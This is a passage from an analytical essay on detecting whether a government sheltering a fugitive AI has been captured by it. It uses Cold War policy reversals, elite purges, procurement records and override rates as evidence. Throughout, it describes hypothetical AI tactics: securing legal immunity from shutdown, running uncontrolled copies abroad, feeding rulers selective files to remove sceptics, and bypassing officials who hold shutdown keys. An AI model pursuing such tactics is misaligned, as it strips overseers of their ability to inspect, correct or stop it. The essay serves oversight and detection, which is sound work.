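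The policy reversal is also easy to date. Parrish and Narinsky (1994) reconstruct the week from Czechoslovak and Soviet archives in *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947*. On 4 July 1947 the Czechoslovak cabinet decided to send a delegate to the Marshall Plan conference in Paris and ministers to Moscow. It formally accepted the conference invitation on 7 July. The ministers saw Stalin late on 9 July, and the cabinet withdrew its acceptance the next day.

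At the meeting Stalin told the visitors to withdraw their acceptance as soon as possible. Masaryk and Drtina asked him and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to help word the refusal, and Stalin suggested they look at how the Bulgarians had done it. Prime Minister Klement Gottwald, who also led the Communist Party, had probably already agreed to withdraw at a private meeting with Stalin earlier that day. Prague later formally declared that it had accepted because of a misinterpretation.

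Finland's refusal to join the Marshall Plan looked different from outside because Finland had not accepted first. It said it wanted to stay out of matters on which the great powers disagreed, a plausible policy for a small country that had fought the Soviet Union twice in eight years and was still waiting for its peace treaty to take effect. But Rupasov, in *USSR and the Compelled Refusal of Finland on the Marshall Plan*, notes that Finnish business circles liked the plan and that the Soviet Union warned it would treat participation as a hostile act. Rentola, in *YYA and the fear of a coup in spring 1948*, says President Paasikivi declined reluctantly.

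An observer in August 1947 might have thought that a free but cautious Finland would decline the Marshall Plan invitation with probability 0.7 and a controlled one with probability 0.95, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Czechoslovakia's government accepted unanimously, then withdrew within a day of its delegation seeing Stalin. If a free government would do that with probability 0.02 and a controlled one with probability 0.2, the ratio is 10. Moscow got the refusal it wanted from both countries, but Czechoslovakia's was much harder to explain without outside control.

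Later events fit that reading. In February 1948 the Communists took full power in Prague. That month Stalin asked Finland for a military pact like those he had made with Hungary and Romania. Paasikivi delayed, insisted that parliament approve any treaty, and stayed out of reach in Helsinki while others negotiated in Moscow. The final treaty covered only an attack through Finland by Germany or its allies and did not require Finland to consult Moscow about its foreign policy. In July the Communists' electoral alliance lost thirteen seats, and Paasikivi appointed a government led by the Social Democrats.

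The Czechoslovak case is hard to interpret, partly because it is unclear what Czechoslovakia wanted. According to the Czechoslovak *Minutes of a Visit to Generalissimo J. V. Stalin*, Masaryk said all the parties had agreed to do nothing against Soviet interests. He might well have told Stalin this whatever he believed, but the cabinet had decided to consult Moscow before the meeting took place. If the cabinet valued the Soviet alliance more than Western credits, its withdrawal reflected its own priorities, even if Stalin decided what it had to give up to keep the alliance.

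Prague's acceptance on 7 July was also less independent than it seemed. On 5 July Molotov had urged Prague to go to Paris, block agreement there, and then walk out with as many other delegations as possible. He reversed this advice on 8 July. A Western diplomat who didn't know about Molotov's request could have taken the acceptance as proof of independence. An official inside a sheltering government should therefore compare the government's changes of course with changes in the AI's advice. If the government keeps changing course when the AI does, even when the AI reverses itself for no reason the government can check, the AI's influence is probably larger than any one decision suggests.

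A government under tighter control might show no turn at all. In 1947, Czechoslovakia agreed to attend the Marshall Plan conference in Paris, then withdrew under Soviet pressure. Stalin told the Czechoslovak delegation that Romania and Bulgaria had asked Moscow what to do about the conference. A government that always consults its AI before committing itself will rarely have to withdraw a public promise, so this sign is most likely to appear while the AI's control is new or incomplete.

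Poland reversed itself in the same few days. On 7 July its foreign minister told the American ambassador he was certain his government would accept. Two evenings later he announced a refusal, using much the same arguments as Stalin was using with the Czechoslovaks. The ambassador concluded that someone higher up had overruled the minister. This is likely, although Parrish and Narinsky had no Polish documents to confirm it. An AI might also have several hosts, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario. If two of them suddenly dropped old policies and gave the same oddly specific reasons, that would be stronger evidence of capture than either reversal alone. An observer would still have to check whether both had received the same threat from a neighbour.

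A single reversal like Czechoslovakia's in 1947 is not enough to establish capture. Finland made a similar one in 1970. Its cabinet declared in January that it would join a Nordic customs union, the president went to the Soviet Union in late February, and on 24 March the government announced that it would not sign for the time being. But three years later Finland got the trade agreement it wanted with the European Economic Community, which Moscow had long disliked and which mattered far more to Finland's economy than the customs union.

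### When the AI is the one that gains

Some policy turns give the AI something it could use to keep itself running or become more powerful. They attract suspicion, but a state racing to build better AI than its rivals would make many of the same choices. The table separates the versions that such a race would explain from those that would still suggest capture.

| What the AI receives | Why a racing state would grant it | A version that would still be telling |
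|---|---|---|
| Electricity in a shortage | Computing is what it is racing for | Arms factories stop while the AI's machines do work that no official can identify |
| Chips | More chips allow more and faster work | The host hands over the chips it needs to build a replacement |
| Legal immunity | Lawsuits would slow the AI's use | The law punishes officials who inspect the AI or switch it off |
| Access to data | Better data improves the AI's work | The AI gets the files on the ruler's bodyguards, and officials lose access to its logs |
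| Copies abroad | A backup would survive an air raid | The copies run in a rival state, and the host has no way to stop them |

A government in an AI race has reason to make its AI more productive, but much less reason to make it harder to stop, because it can demand more from an AI it can still threaten to switch off. The probability that a government gives data centres priority for electricity might be 0.9 if an AI has captured it and 0.8 if it is only racing, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. The probability that it passes a law sending officials to prison for disconnecting the AI might be 0.2 if captured and 0.02 if only racing, a ratio of 10.

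Suppose the grid operator has to cut 100 megawatts during a power shortage, and the AI's data centres are using 300. The ministries can account for 180 of those, which run weapons design, code-breaking and tax collection. The AI says it needs the other 120 for maintenance and research. A government racing its rivals would probably start by cutting the work it can't identify, or at least demand to know what it is. If it shuts a missile factory instead and asks no questions, the race is a poor explanation for its choice. The race would be a better explanation if engineers outside the AI's control had confirmed that the 120 megawatts were training a more capable system for the government.

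Immunity can also serve the government's own interests. A government may shield hospitals from lawsuits over an AI's mistakes because it wants doctors to adopt the AI quickly. It may restrict access to the off switch to keep foreign agents from using it, but it would normally leave the switch with a few people it trusted. Fear of sabotage does not explain a law that denies the switch even to the ruler or requires the AI's agreement for every shutdown.

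Copies abroad are the hardest of these grants to explain as part of a race, because a host usually wants an advantage that its rivals lack. A copy in another country could sell its services there and would make the AI less dependent on its first host. Governments can still have good reasons to keep important systems abroad. Estonia keeps copies of essential government databases in Luxembourg so that the state can continue to work if it loses its own data centres, and a host that feared bombing might do the same with its AI. Whom the foreign copy protects depends on who can start and stop it. A dormant backup that needs two keys from the host's defence ministry protects the host. If the copy is already running and takes orders from neither government, it protects the AI instead.

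If the main rival falls behind, or the two sides agree to limit their computing, a government that made sacrifices for the race should begin to reverse some of them. It might return electricity to factories or reopen a project to train its own model. Slow progress would be weak evidence of capture, because emergency measures often outlast the emergency in ordinary politics. If the government kept adding to the AI's privileges as its rival fell behind, that would be much harder to explain without capture.

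### Traces in budgets and contracts

Allocating resources usually leaves paperwork, so procurement and budget records are an obvious place to look for these policy turns. In a June 2026 study of open-source intelligence (intelligence from publicly available information), Bollinger and colleagues assess how much such records could reveal. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields including AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. The interviews followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear without revealing who said it.

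Bollinger and colleagues distinguish two threats. One is a power-seeking agent that escapes its developer and gathers computers, money and labour. In the other, which they call institutional compromise, an institution deliberately gives an AI access to powerful systems, and the AI does significant harm by exploiting or mishandling that access. Their example of the second is the defence ministry whose supply system could no longer be overridden without disruption. They think institutional compromise is the nearer danger because today's AI systems already have the abilities it requires.

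The proposed signs are mostly routine administrative changes. Purchases become concentrated among fewer suppliers, spending departs from the government's stated strategy, and successive small contract changes extend what the AI is allowed to do. Results also stop matching the institution's stated aims. Senior officials may begin to call a service "AI-driven" instead of "AI-assisted", and safety jobs may disappear from public advertisements. Many of the records that would show these changes go back decades, so an analyst can compare the years before and after an AI arrived.

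This might happen through a series of contract amendments. Suppose an energy ministry hires an AI service to forecast demand. The first amendment lets it schedule repairs, the second lets it choose among approved suppliers, and the third lets it order equipment up to a fixed sum. A year later the ministry doubles the sum, and the AI buys chips. No single amendment would alarm the official who signs it, but comparing the original contract with the latest version would show that a forecasting service now buys its own hardware.

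Bollinger and colleagues rate 12 kinds of trace by how feasible they are to monitor and how much they would help to detect a loss of control. Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings score high for feasibility and medium for detection value. Unexpected outside connections or copying across computer systems, which would help show whether the AI has copies abroad, score high for detection value but low for feasibility unless regulators can access private data. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tested them against a real case.

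The medium score seems about right, since corruption and incompetence also lead to concentrated contracts and overspending. The high score for feasibility probably doesn't apply to many hosts of a fugitive AI. It depends on the institution publishing its accounts or having to answer requests for them, and a dictatorship that has secretly taken in a foreign company's AI is unlikely to list the servers in its budget. Outsiders might learn more from the records of countries that sell it chips or electrical transformers.

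Bollinger and colleagues conclude that outsiders, even with good records, could notice some effects of institutional compromise but would be unlikely to catch the compromise itself. The AI has permission to use the systems it uses, so there is no break-in to find. Only insiders can check whether its recommendations depart from what commanders wanted and whether its explanations stand up to serious questioning. The researchers expect detection to become easier if a compromised AI starts acquiring outside resources without permission. A sheltered AI might never need to, since its host can buy the resources for it.

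A series of odd purchases could also come from a ministry simply relying on an AI with badly chosen targets, as the defence ministry in the study did. An official with access to the files can check this by finding the original request behind each purchase, identifying which target it served, and seeing whether the purchases stop when the ministry changes that target.

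## Removal of officials who distrusted the AI

Checking an AI's purchases requires officials who are willing to doubt it, and those officials may lose their jobs. Suppose a deputy finance minister has her staff redo some of the AI's calculations by hand every month. In the AI's third year, the president dismisses her for corruption. A captured president would have a reason to dismiss her, but so would one who had discovered that she took bribes.

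Officials who distrust the AI are often the people who can still give the ruler the other side of the case, so their removal can help cause capture as well as being a sign of it. The AI can get an official removed without having the power to dismiss anyone. For example, if it audits twenty ministers' expenses and finds irregularities in eight, it can send the president only the file on the minister who distrusts it, and everything in that file may be true.

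### Why autocrats purge anyway

The people best placed to overthrow a dictator are his own generals and ministers, and many dictators remove some of them before they can try. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) examines which ones, using data on 572 people who sat in the top ruling bodies of 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020, including the Soviet Politburo and Iraq's Revolutionary Command Council. It counts people as purged only if the regime expelled them from the ruling body and every other leadership post. This happened to 91 people, or 15.9%. Members served 7.3 years on average, so the rate was about 2% per member per year. Goldring and Matthews chose the 16 bodies for variety and not at random, so other dictatorships could have quite different rates.

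The dictators purged 31.7% of founding members but only 10.5% of those who joined later. The gap remained when Goldring and Matthews controlled for age, length of service, military background and type of regime. They argue that founding members are more dangerous because they have their own followers and know one another well enough to plot. Founding members are also best placed to contradict an AI in a cabinet meeting, while a minister who owes his career to last year's promotion may keep his doubts to himself. A government's known sceptics will therefore tend to include people whom a dictator was more likely to purge anyway.

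*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) examines when rulers purge their armed forces and security services. It covers 438 leaders in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003 and records purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Sudduth excluded dismissals for incompetence but included the removal of officers who criticised the ruler's policies. By that standard, a president who sacks a general for criticising his AI project has carried out an ordinary purge, so even proof that an official lost his job for distrusting the AI would not prove that the AI had captured the government.

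Sudduth's formal model explains why a ruler would purge his officers when he looks safe. Suppose the officers are divided this year and a coup would have a 20% chance of success, but they expect that chance to recover to 50% next year. The ruler can purge enough of them to keep next year's chance at 20%. The officers gain nothing by striking now, so they put up with it. If he purged more, they would do better to strike at once. In the data, rulers were more likely to purge when the estimated risk of a coup was below its usual level for their country.

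A sheltered AI could make it safer for a ruler to purge officials. If it reads officers' messages, they may be unable to organise a coup until they find a way round the surveillance. A wave of dismissals soon after the AI arrives might therefore mean only that the ruler felt safe enough to carry out a purge he had long wanted.

### China's generals

China has been purging its military leadership since 2023, with no known involvement by a sheltered AI. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022. They inferred from absences at important meetings that another 65 were missing or possibly purged. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or became one later, 41 were in one of these two groups by February 2026. The inference from absence can be wrong, since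 one regional commander went missing and then reappeared.

The purges continued through the year. In August, China removed Zhang Youxia, its most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff, from the state's top military commission. That left two active members out of seven, one of them President Xi Jinping (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). In September, the Communist Party expelled both men for alleged disloyalty and corruption (The Straits Times, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, 2026). A party meeting in late October confirmed the expulsion of 33 officials, a record for such a meeting. Sixteen of them were generals, according to Khaama Press' *China’s Record Party Purge*. In November, four major generals gave up their seats in the national legislature (Okezone, *China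 Luncurkan Fase Baru Kampanye Antikorupsi*, 2026).

If China had taken in a fugitive AI in 2022 and ten of those 47 generals had criticised it, an observer in February 2026 might have found nine of the ten gone or missing. That would look damning even though the rate for the whole group was 87%, so about nine of the ten would have fallen whatever they thought of the AI.

Few governments purge on this scale. The China scholar Taylor Fravel, writing in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, calls the wave unprecedented in the army's history. Its causes are still disputed. Lin and colleagues mention corruption, poor performance, doubts about loyalty, and officers building their own networks. The Khaama Press commentary accepts that corruption is real but argues that the campaign now mainly aims to secure control before the 2027 party congress. After years of close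 study, specialists still disagree about why Xi removed his generals, and they would probably have at least as much trouble explaining removals in a secretive government that had an AI among its advisers.

### The deer and the horse

Some purges begin with a test of obedience. In 207 BC Zhao Gao, the chancellor of China's Qin dynasty, was planning a revolt but feared that the court would not follow him. Niu (2026) translates the historian Sima Qian's account in *The Chancellor Trap*, a paper on how AI could hollow out a government's authority. Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed, asked whether the chancellor had made a mistake, and turned to the officials around him. Some kept quiet, some agreed with Zhao Gao to flatter him, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who had said "deer" secretly prosecuted, and after that the whole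 court feared him.

Chancellor Zhao Gao's test worked because nobody could honestly mistake a deer for a horse. If he had asked about a tax, an official might have agreed with him out of conviction. Calling the deer a horse showed obedience, so he knew to prosecute the officials who called it a deer, since they had shown they would contradict him in public.

The officials also learned from the test that they could no longer count on one another, even when they privately agreed. Before it, each might have hoped that the others would stand up to Zhao Gao. Afterwards, each had heard colleagues deny what everyone could see, and had reason to think that an honest answer would bring ruin. Most of them therefore had good reason to keep quiet.

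A government that shelters an AI might test whether officials trust it by asking them to endorse one of its forecasts. Suppose the AI predicts a record harvest in a year when every minister has driven past dead fields, and the president's office asks each minister to sign the prediction. An observer should note who refuses and what happens to them over the following year, including any dismissal or prosecution on charges unrelated to farming. If the dismissals then stop, events may have persuaded the remaining sceptics, or they may just have stopped talking.

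Dictators can set such tests themselves, so it matters who learns from the answers. In the story, the emperor did not know about the test, and the officials who said "horse" refused to back him on something he could see for himself. If a president seems as puzzled by the harvest forecast as his ministers are, he probably isn't testing them.

Sima Qian wrote about a century later, under the dynasty that had replaced the Qin, and he or his sources may have embellished or invented the scene. The story is a clear example of how a test of obedience can work, but it isn't evidence of how often powerful advisers use one.

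### Comparing sceptics with their colleagues

A government that removes half of its senior officials without regard to their views will still remove about half of those who distrusted the AI. An observer therefore has to compare these sceptics with colleagues who faced a similar risk of removal for other reasons, which takes some preparation.

The observer first needs a rule for what counts as a removal. The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* notes that some scholars count only cases that end in prison or death as purges, while others include dismissals and demotions. Baturo and Olar warn that it is easy to lump purges together with ordinary reshuffles. One workable rule is to count an official as removed if he loses his post and does not get another with similar powers within a year. The observer should choose the rule before looking at which officials lost their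 posts, because he may otherwise be tempted to call a transfer a purge only when the official was a sceptic.

The next step is to list every official who held comparable rank on a date before the first removal. Someone who doesn't know what happened to them later then marks each official as a sceptic or not, using speeches, minutes and interviews from before that date. Views expressed after the removals began are much less reliable, because officials who have seen a sceptic removed will hide their doubts, and a minister who lost his job for taking bribes may claim he lost it for opposing the AI.

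Suppose the list has 40 officials, ten of whom are sceptics. Over two years the government removes five of the sceptics (50%) and six of the other 30 (20%). If it had chosen those 11 officials at random, at least five would have been sceptics about 8% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.08 on a Fisher exact test). The gap is suggestive, but an observer who made the same comparison in a dozen ordinary countries would expect to find about one this large.

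The 8% is neither the probability that the government is free of capture nor a likelihood ratio. Even with the best-fitting risks for the two groups, 50% and 20%, the figures are only about five times as likely as they would be if all 40 officials had faced the same risk of 27.5%. The likelihood ratio for capture is probably lower than five, because a ruler firmly in charge may also target people who attack a project he likes.

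The gap may also have an ordinary cause. Suppose the president had been attacking one faction since before the AI arrived, and four of the five sceptics who lost their posts belonged to it. The faction has ten members on the list, five of them sceptics.

| Officials | Sceptics removed | Others removed |
|---|---|---|
| In the faction | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Outside the faction | 1 of 5 | 2 of 25 |
| All | 5 of 10 | 6 of 30 |

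Inside the faction, the government removed sceptics and non-sceptics at the same rate. Outside it, the government removed 20% of sceptics and 8% of non-sceptics, but the 20% was only one person. If the observer repeats the test and compares faction members only with each other, and outsiders only with each other, five or more sceptics would be removed by chance about 48% of the time. The original gap arose mostly because half of the sceptics belonged to the faction, compared with one in six non-sceptics.

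Comparing members of the faction only with one another would be a mistake if the president attacked the faction because it opposed the AI. The attack would then be how the sceptics lost their posts, and the comparison would hide this. The observer therefore needs to know when the attack began and what prompted it.

The comparison should also account for corruption cases and closeness to the ruler. An investigation that opened before the AI arrived points to an ordinary cause, and so does a quarrel with the ruler's family. But 40 officials are too few to account for everything at once, since three yes-or-no traits would split them into eight groups of about five. It may be more useful to pair each removed sceptic with the most similar colleague who trusted the AI, and find out why only one was removed. If both took money from the same contractor and the government prosecuted only the sceptic,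 corruption doesn't explain the choice.

### What would make a removal more suspicious

An accusation is more suspicious when all the evidence for it came from the AI. Suppose the AI reports that the deputy finance minister sent $2 million to her brother's company. If the foreign bank that received the money confirms the payment, she may well be corrupt, although someone should still ask why the AI investigated her and not her colleagues. If the payment appears only in a ledger that the AI maintains, a government official should request a copy of the record from a source the AI can't edit, and note who tries to prevent this. Outsiders will rarely be able to check. The Chinese party's October announcement spoke of "serious violations of discipline and law", according to Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials*, and even a dictatorship with a solid case might say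 no more than that.

A removal is harder to explain as the ruler's own decision if it weakens his hold on power. Weakening his army is not enough, because many rulers knowingly accept that. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth, 2026), an article on the Chinese purges, points out that a commander who wins battles easily could also organise a plot, which makes competence itself a reason for removal. In 2024 China launched large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of events that angered it. In 2025 it took 19 days on one occasion and 12 on another, and Lin and colleagues think the purges probably caused the delays. Xi may have accepted the delays in exchange for generals who were less likely to plot against him.

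A ruler's decision to remove an official is stranger when that official protects him and could not easily take power himself, such as a bodyguard chief with no troops or followers of his own. Personal closeness alone does not make a removal strange. Zhang Youxia's family had long-standing ties to Xi's, but he fell anyway after gaining great influence in the army. Removals are also harder to explain when the ruler is losing a war and dismisses his best generals after they question the AI's battle plans. Saddam Hussein purged capable officers for years but began promoting on merit once he realised that he could lose power if he lost the war with Iran. Sudduth notes, however, that some rulers keep purging even under serious foreign threat.

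Empty posts are common after a large purge. Of 52 key Chinese military posts that Lin and colleagues examined in February 2026, only 11 had regular holders. Acting officers filled 23, and 12 appeared to be vacant. In August many senior posts still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Vacancies are stronger evidence of capture when the government fills most posts but leaves open the ones with authority over the AI, such as the inspector of its data centres or the officer who holds a shutdown key, and stronger still if the AI takes over the work of those posts.

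### Would a capable AI need a purge?

A capable AI might have better ways to deal with its critics than removing them, because purges attract attention and the victims sometimes fight back. When Pakistan's prime minister dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999, the army removed the prime minister within 17 hours. An AI could instead try to persuade a sceptical minister, have the president promote him to a grand post with no power over the AI, or arrange for decisions to bypass him.

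After a major rebellion in the eighth century, China's Tang emperors bypassed the slow civil service by using palace eunuchs to send urgent military orders. Niu describes how these messengers gained the authority to put some reports in front of the emperor and delay others, until their power exceeded the chancellor's. The officials they bypassed kept their titles. An AI that already sorts a president's reading would start from a position similar to the eunuchs'.

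Some officials are hard to bypass. Even if the AI keeps papers from them, an engineer can still use a manual switch, and a general can still command the soldiers who guard the data centre. Others may be hard to persuade because they refuse to talk to the AI at all. Promoting a critic also shows his colleagues that criticism is rewarded, while dismissing him may silence many of them. An AI would therefore have most reason to remove sceptics early, when they could still stop it, and it might need to remove only a few. Observers should watch officials who could block the AI more closely than its loudest critics.

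Methods gentler than dismissal also leave traces, so the observer should record what happened to every sceptic on the list, not only those who lost their posts. One may have moved to a ceremonial job, and another may have stopped receiving cabinet papers. If several changed their minds, it matters whether they can point to results confirmed by people outside the AI's influence or came round after months of private conversations with it.

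The lack of a purge should reassure an observer only slightly. Suppose a captured government has a 30% chance of removing sceptics at a clearly higher rate than their colleagues, and any other government sheltering an AI has a 10% chance. Finding such a gap would raise a 2% estimate of capture to about 6%, while finding none would lower it only to about 1.6%.

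## Shrinking human roles in decisions

A government can lose its checks on an AI without dismissing anyone. An engineer who used to write reports for her minister may keep her job and salary, but the AI now writes the reports and she initials them. Human roles also shrink in governments that haven't been captured, so an insider can learn more by following individual decisions and recording where people stopped affecting them.

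After a dry winter, the water minister of a country that shelters an AI might have to divide a reservoir's water among two farming valleys, a city, and the data centre that runs the AI, which needs water for cooling. Somebody gathers the facts, draws up the options and writes the decision. The minister approves it, and somebody opens the gates of the dam. The AI could take over any of these steps while people kept doing the rest.

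### Facts and options

Before the AI arrived, the ministry's hydrologists chose about 60 documents each spring for the minister's file, including river readings, crop forecasts and letters from mayors. Now the AI searches 4,000 documents and picks 60. The file is as long as before and may well be better, but nobody in the ministry has read the other 3,940 documents, which include an engineer's note on how the data centre could switch to treated waste water.

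An insider could record who chose each document in the file, but a record of the rejected documents would help more. Niu suggests that an AI system should attach to each important answer a list of the documents it used, those it found but ranked too low to include, and the passages it cut for length, with a standard reason for each omission. An auditor could then see whether the same kind of document is repeatedly left out. Because a sheltered AI would be reporting on its own choices, an expert such as a hydrologist should also search the archive by hand for a few decisions a year and compare her file with the AI's.

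The insider should also record how many options reach the minister and who thought of them. The number alone can mislead, because two serious options are better than one serious option and four absurd ones. It helps to list every option staff proposed and note where each one was dropped. If the hydrologists have suggested waste water three years in a row and the minister has never heard of it, someone or something else rejected the idea before it reached her.

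In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as the minister for public procurement, with the job of rooting out corruption in government contracts. Enio Kaso, who helped build Diella, said in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) that they planned for Diella to draft the terms of a contract, propose the criteria bidders must meet, and estimate the maximum price from past contracts and from tax and customs data. Kaso said the human who accepts its suggestions would always remain responsible.

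Whoever writes the criteria has a large say in who can win. If eight firms could build a bridge but the criteria demand experience that only two of them have, the official who picks the winner can choose only between those two. Corrupt officials have long written criteria this way to help their friends, and software may do better because it has no personal ties to the bidders. An observer in Tirana would learn much more from counting how often officials rewrite Diella's criteria than from Diella's title.

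### The emperor's red brush

In Niu's "Chancellor Trap", a ruler keeps the right to decide but loses control to whoever selects the information, writes the drafts and defines success. Niu's example of control over information is the Tang eunuchs who chose which reports the emperor saw first. For drafting, Niu uses the Ming dynasty, whose first emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 so that he could rule alone.

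No single person could answer all the papers that arrived from the provinces, so a group of secretaries began to read them and attach a slip with a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write his own reply. According to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed and dismissed whatever they rejected.

The secretaries had power because approving a reply took the emperor less effort than writing one. Suppose he receives 100 papers a day, and approving a secretary's draft reply takes him a minute while writing his own takes an hour. If he rejects ten drafts, he works eleven and a half hours. He will soon learn to reject only the worst, and the secretaries can then get their way on anything that isn't worth an hour of his time.

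Niu argues that blame pushes modern officials in the same direction. An official who overrules the software and is wrong must answer for the mistake alone, while one who followed the software can point to its good record. Officials may therefore accept advice they doubt, even though nobody has persuaded or threatened them.

The comparison with the Ming court does not hold in one respect, because a minister who dislikes an AI's draft can get one that argues the opposite within a minute. AI therefore makes drafts easier to reject as well as to approve. Finding out whether a draft is wrong still takes a lot of work. The minister would have to go back to the river readings, and a fluent draft gives her no obvious reason to do so.

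An insider can compare the AI's draft with the version the minister signs, looking at changes of substance more than wording. If her staff change only 2% of the words but reallocate a million cubic metres of water from the data centre to the city, they are still making decisions, whereas rewriting half the sentences and leaving every number unchanged is only editing.

### Drafting in the British government

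British officials already use AI for a good deal of this work, and no one has suggested that Britain is sheltering a fugitive AI. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reports from unnamed officials that an act of parliament contains text written by a large language model (the kind of AI that writes prose). He also reports that the government used AI to analyse departments' funding bids in its 2025 spending review. The spending review probably matters more, because a summary of the bids can affect which ones look reasonable.

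In the civil service's 2025 staff survey, 27% of respondents estimated that AI saved them an hour or more a week, according to HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*. In the Foreign Office, 48% did. A study of one government AI tool found that it saved time on some tasks, such as producing research, while others, such as analysing data, took longer.

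It can be hard to establish afterwards what an AI contributed, even to a single speech. In November 2026 a newspaper published photographs of an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking ChatGPT to make a draft speech more emotive. The government said that none of the suggestions reached the final version, according to The Straits Times' *PM’s speeches are mostly all his own work, says UK government*. HeadTopics reports that the chatbot had proposed a passage on the clubs and choirs that disappeared with Britain's old industries. It also reports that Burnham then spoke about closed mines and factories, which a Labour leader might well have done anyway.

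The *Telegraph* newspaper checked government documents for AI-written text and found as much as 85%, according to AiF's *Telegraph* (2026), a Russian news summary. This maximum doesn't show how much AI-written text a typical document contains. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the practice in a radio interview quoted by Lynch in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. He said that the percentage was probably the wrong thing to look at, and that AI should do the basic research and writing so that officials can concentrate on judgement and advice.

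Narayan is right about the percentage, since a minister could make her own decision, dictate it in two sentences and let an AI write the other ten pages. But he counts research among the basic tasks, and an official who judges from facts an AI selected may never learn what it left out. His defence works if officials regularly check the selection. Britain's defence ministry leaves it to individual staff to verify AI output and doesn't centrally track the use of AI in policy documents (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). It would therefore have trouble showing how often anyone had checked.

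### Approval and the override rate

The override rate is the share of an AI's recommendations that officials reject or change. It is easy to calculate from a log, and a low rate looks like proof that officials approve everything without thinking. Suppose the water ministry has two regional offices that each handle 1,000 requests from farmers for extra water, and the AI makes 20 wrong recommendations in each.

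| | Eastern office | Western office |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 10 (1.0%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 26 | 6 |

The last row treats every override of a wrong recommendation as a correction and every override of a correct one as a mistake. The two offices' override rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the western office catches 80% of the AI's errors and the eastern office 10%. If the eastern office had accepted every AI recommendation, it would have made 20 wrong decisions instead of 26.

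A very low override rate can be a sign of perfect supervision. If the AI made only two mistakes in 1,000 cases, officials who caught both and changed nothing else would have an override rate of 0.2%. Nor does a high rate show that officials are supervising well. If the AI made 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, officials who overrode 100 recommendations at random would catch about two of the mistakes and reverse about 98 correct recommendations.

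To interpret an override rate, an insider has to know how many recommendations were wrong, which the log doesn't show. Experts can estimate this by redoing a random sample of the accepted cases by hand. In a sample of 100, they would find about two errors on average in the eastern office and fewer than one in the western office, so they would need a much larger sample to tell the offices apart reliably.

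Planting errors is a quicker way to test whether officials catch the AI's mistakes. A supervisor inserts errors into 20 correct recommendations before officials see them, counts how many the officials catch, and corrects the rest before they take effect. Officials who normally catch one error in ten would almost never catch ten of the 20. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, because someone who spots a misplaced decimal point may still miss a plausible but false crop forecast.

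The time officials spend on each case is also worth recording. An official who approves 300 cases in a working day of seven and a half hours spends an average of 90 seconds on each. If a file takes ten minutes to read, she can't be reading most of them. Longer times are harder to interpret, since she might have the file open while doing something else.

A formal power to override software can have little effect, even when the software is much simpler than the AI considered here. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. According to Niu, case officers could in theory review each file, but a high-risk label led to strict enforcement and debt collection that families found almost impossible to reverse. A parliamentary inquiry reported on the resulting injustice in 2020.

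In Australia, the automated Robodebt scheme left welfare recipients to prove that they did not owe the debts it assigned them, and the government eventually held a royal commission into it. Robodebt had no aims of its own, and a low override rate would mainly have reflected how hard it was to object.

### Whether staff could still do the work

After a minister approves a water allocation, someone still has to open the gates. An insider can record how many employees know how to work the gates by hand, when they last did it, and whether they still have the keys and passwords. Employees can lose either the skill or the access without losing the other. For example, ten operators may remember exactly what to do but find that the control room no longer accepts their commands.

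The same applies to the earlier steps. Once a year the ministry could have a few hydrologists prepare the allocation without the AI, using the river readings and their own calculations. Suppose they need four days in the first year and their estimate of the reservoir's inflow is 5% off, but in the fourth year they need three weeks and are 30% off. The ministry has become more reliant on the AI, and the minister can no longer use her staff to check it during a drought.

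People lose skills they don't practise, so officials' ability to work without the AI would normally decline even if the AI were perfectly obedient. It is stranger if a ministry still holds fire and flood drills, and only the exercise without the AI is repeatedly dropped from the calendar.

### Decline without a plot

People could lose influence over a state even if no AI tried to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments need them to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the ministries. If AI did most of that work, a government would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them.

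Human roles in government can shrink without anyone intending it. A government may adopt AI because its rivals are doing so, because it costs less than civil servants, or because obedient software won't take bribes or build a political following. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them, and even what the existing law says. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, so human skills can decline before AI is ready to do the work.

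Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same pressures also affect courts, markets and public opinion, which might otherwise push back, and that using one of these to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a state that supports everyone who has lost work to AI gains a new kind of power over them. Their argument is about incentives, and they have no example of a government that has completed this process. They may also underestimate how hard politicians would fight to keep their influence. But the argument is useful for judging a host even if it is wrong about how the process ends, because the early stages are already visible in ordinary governments.

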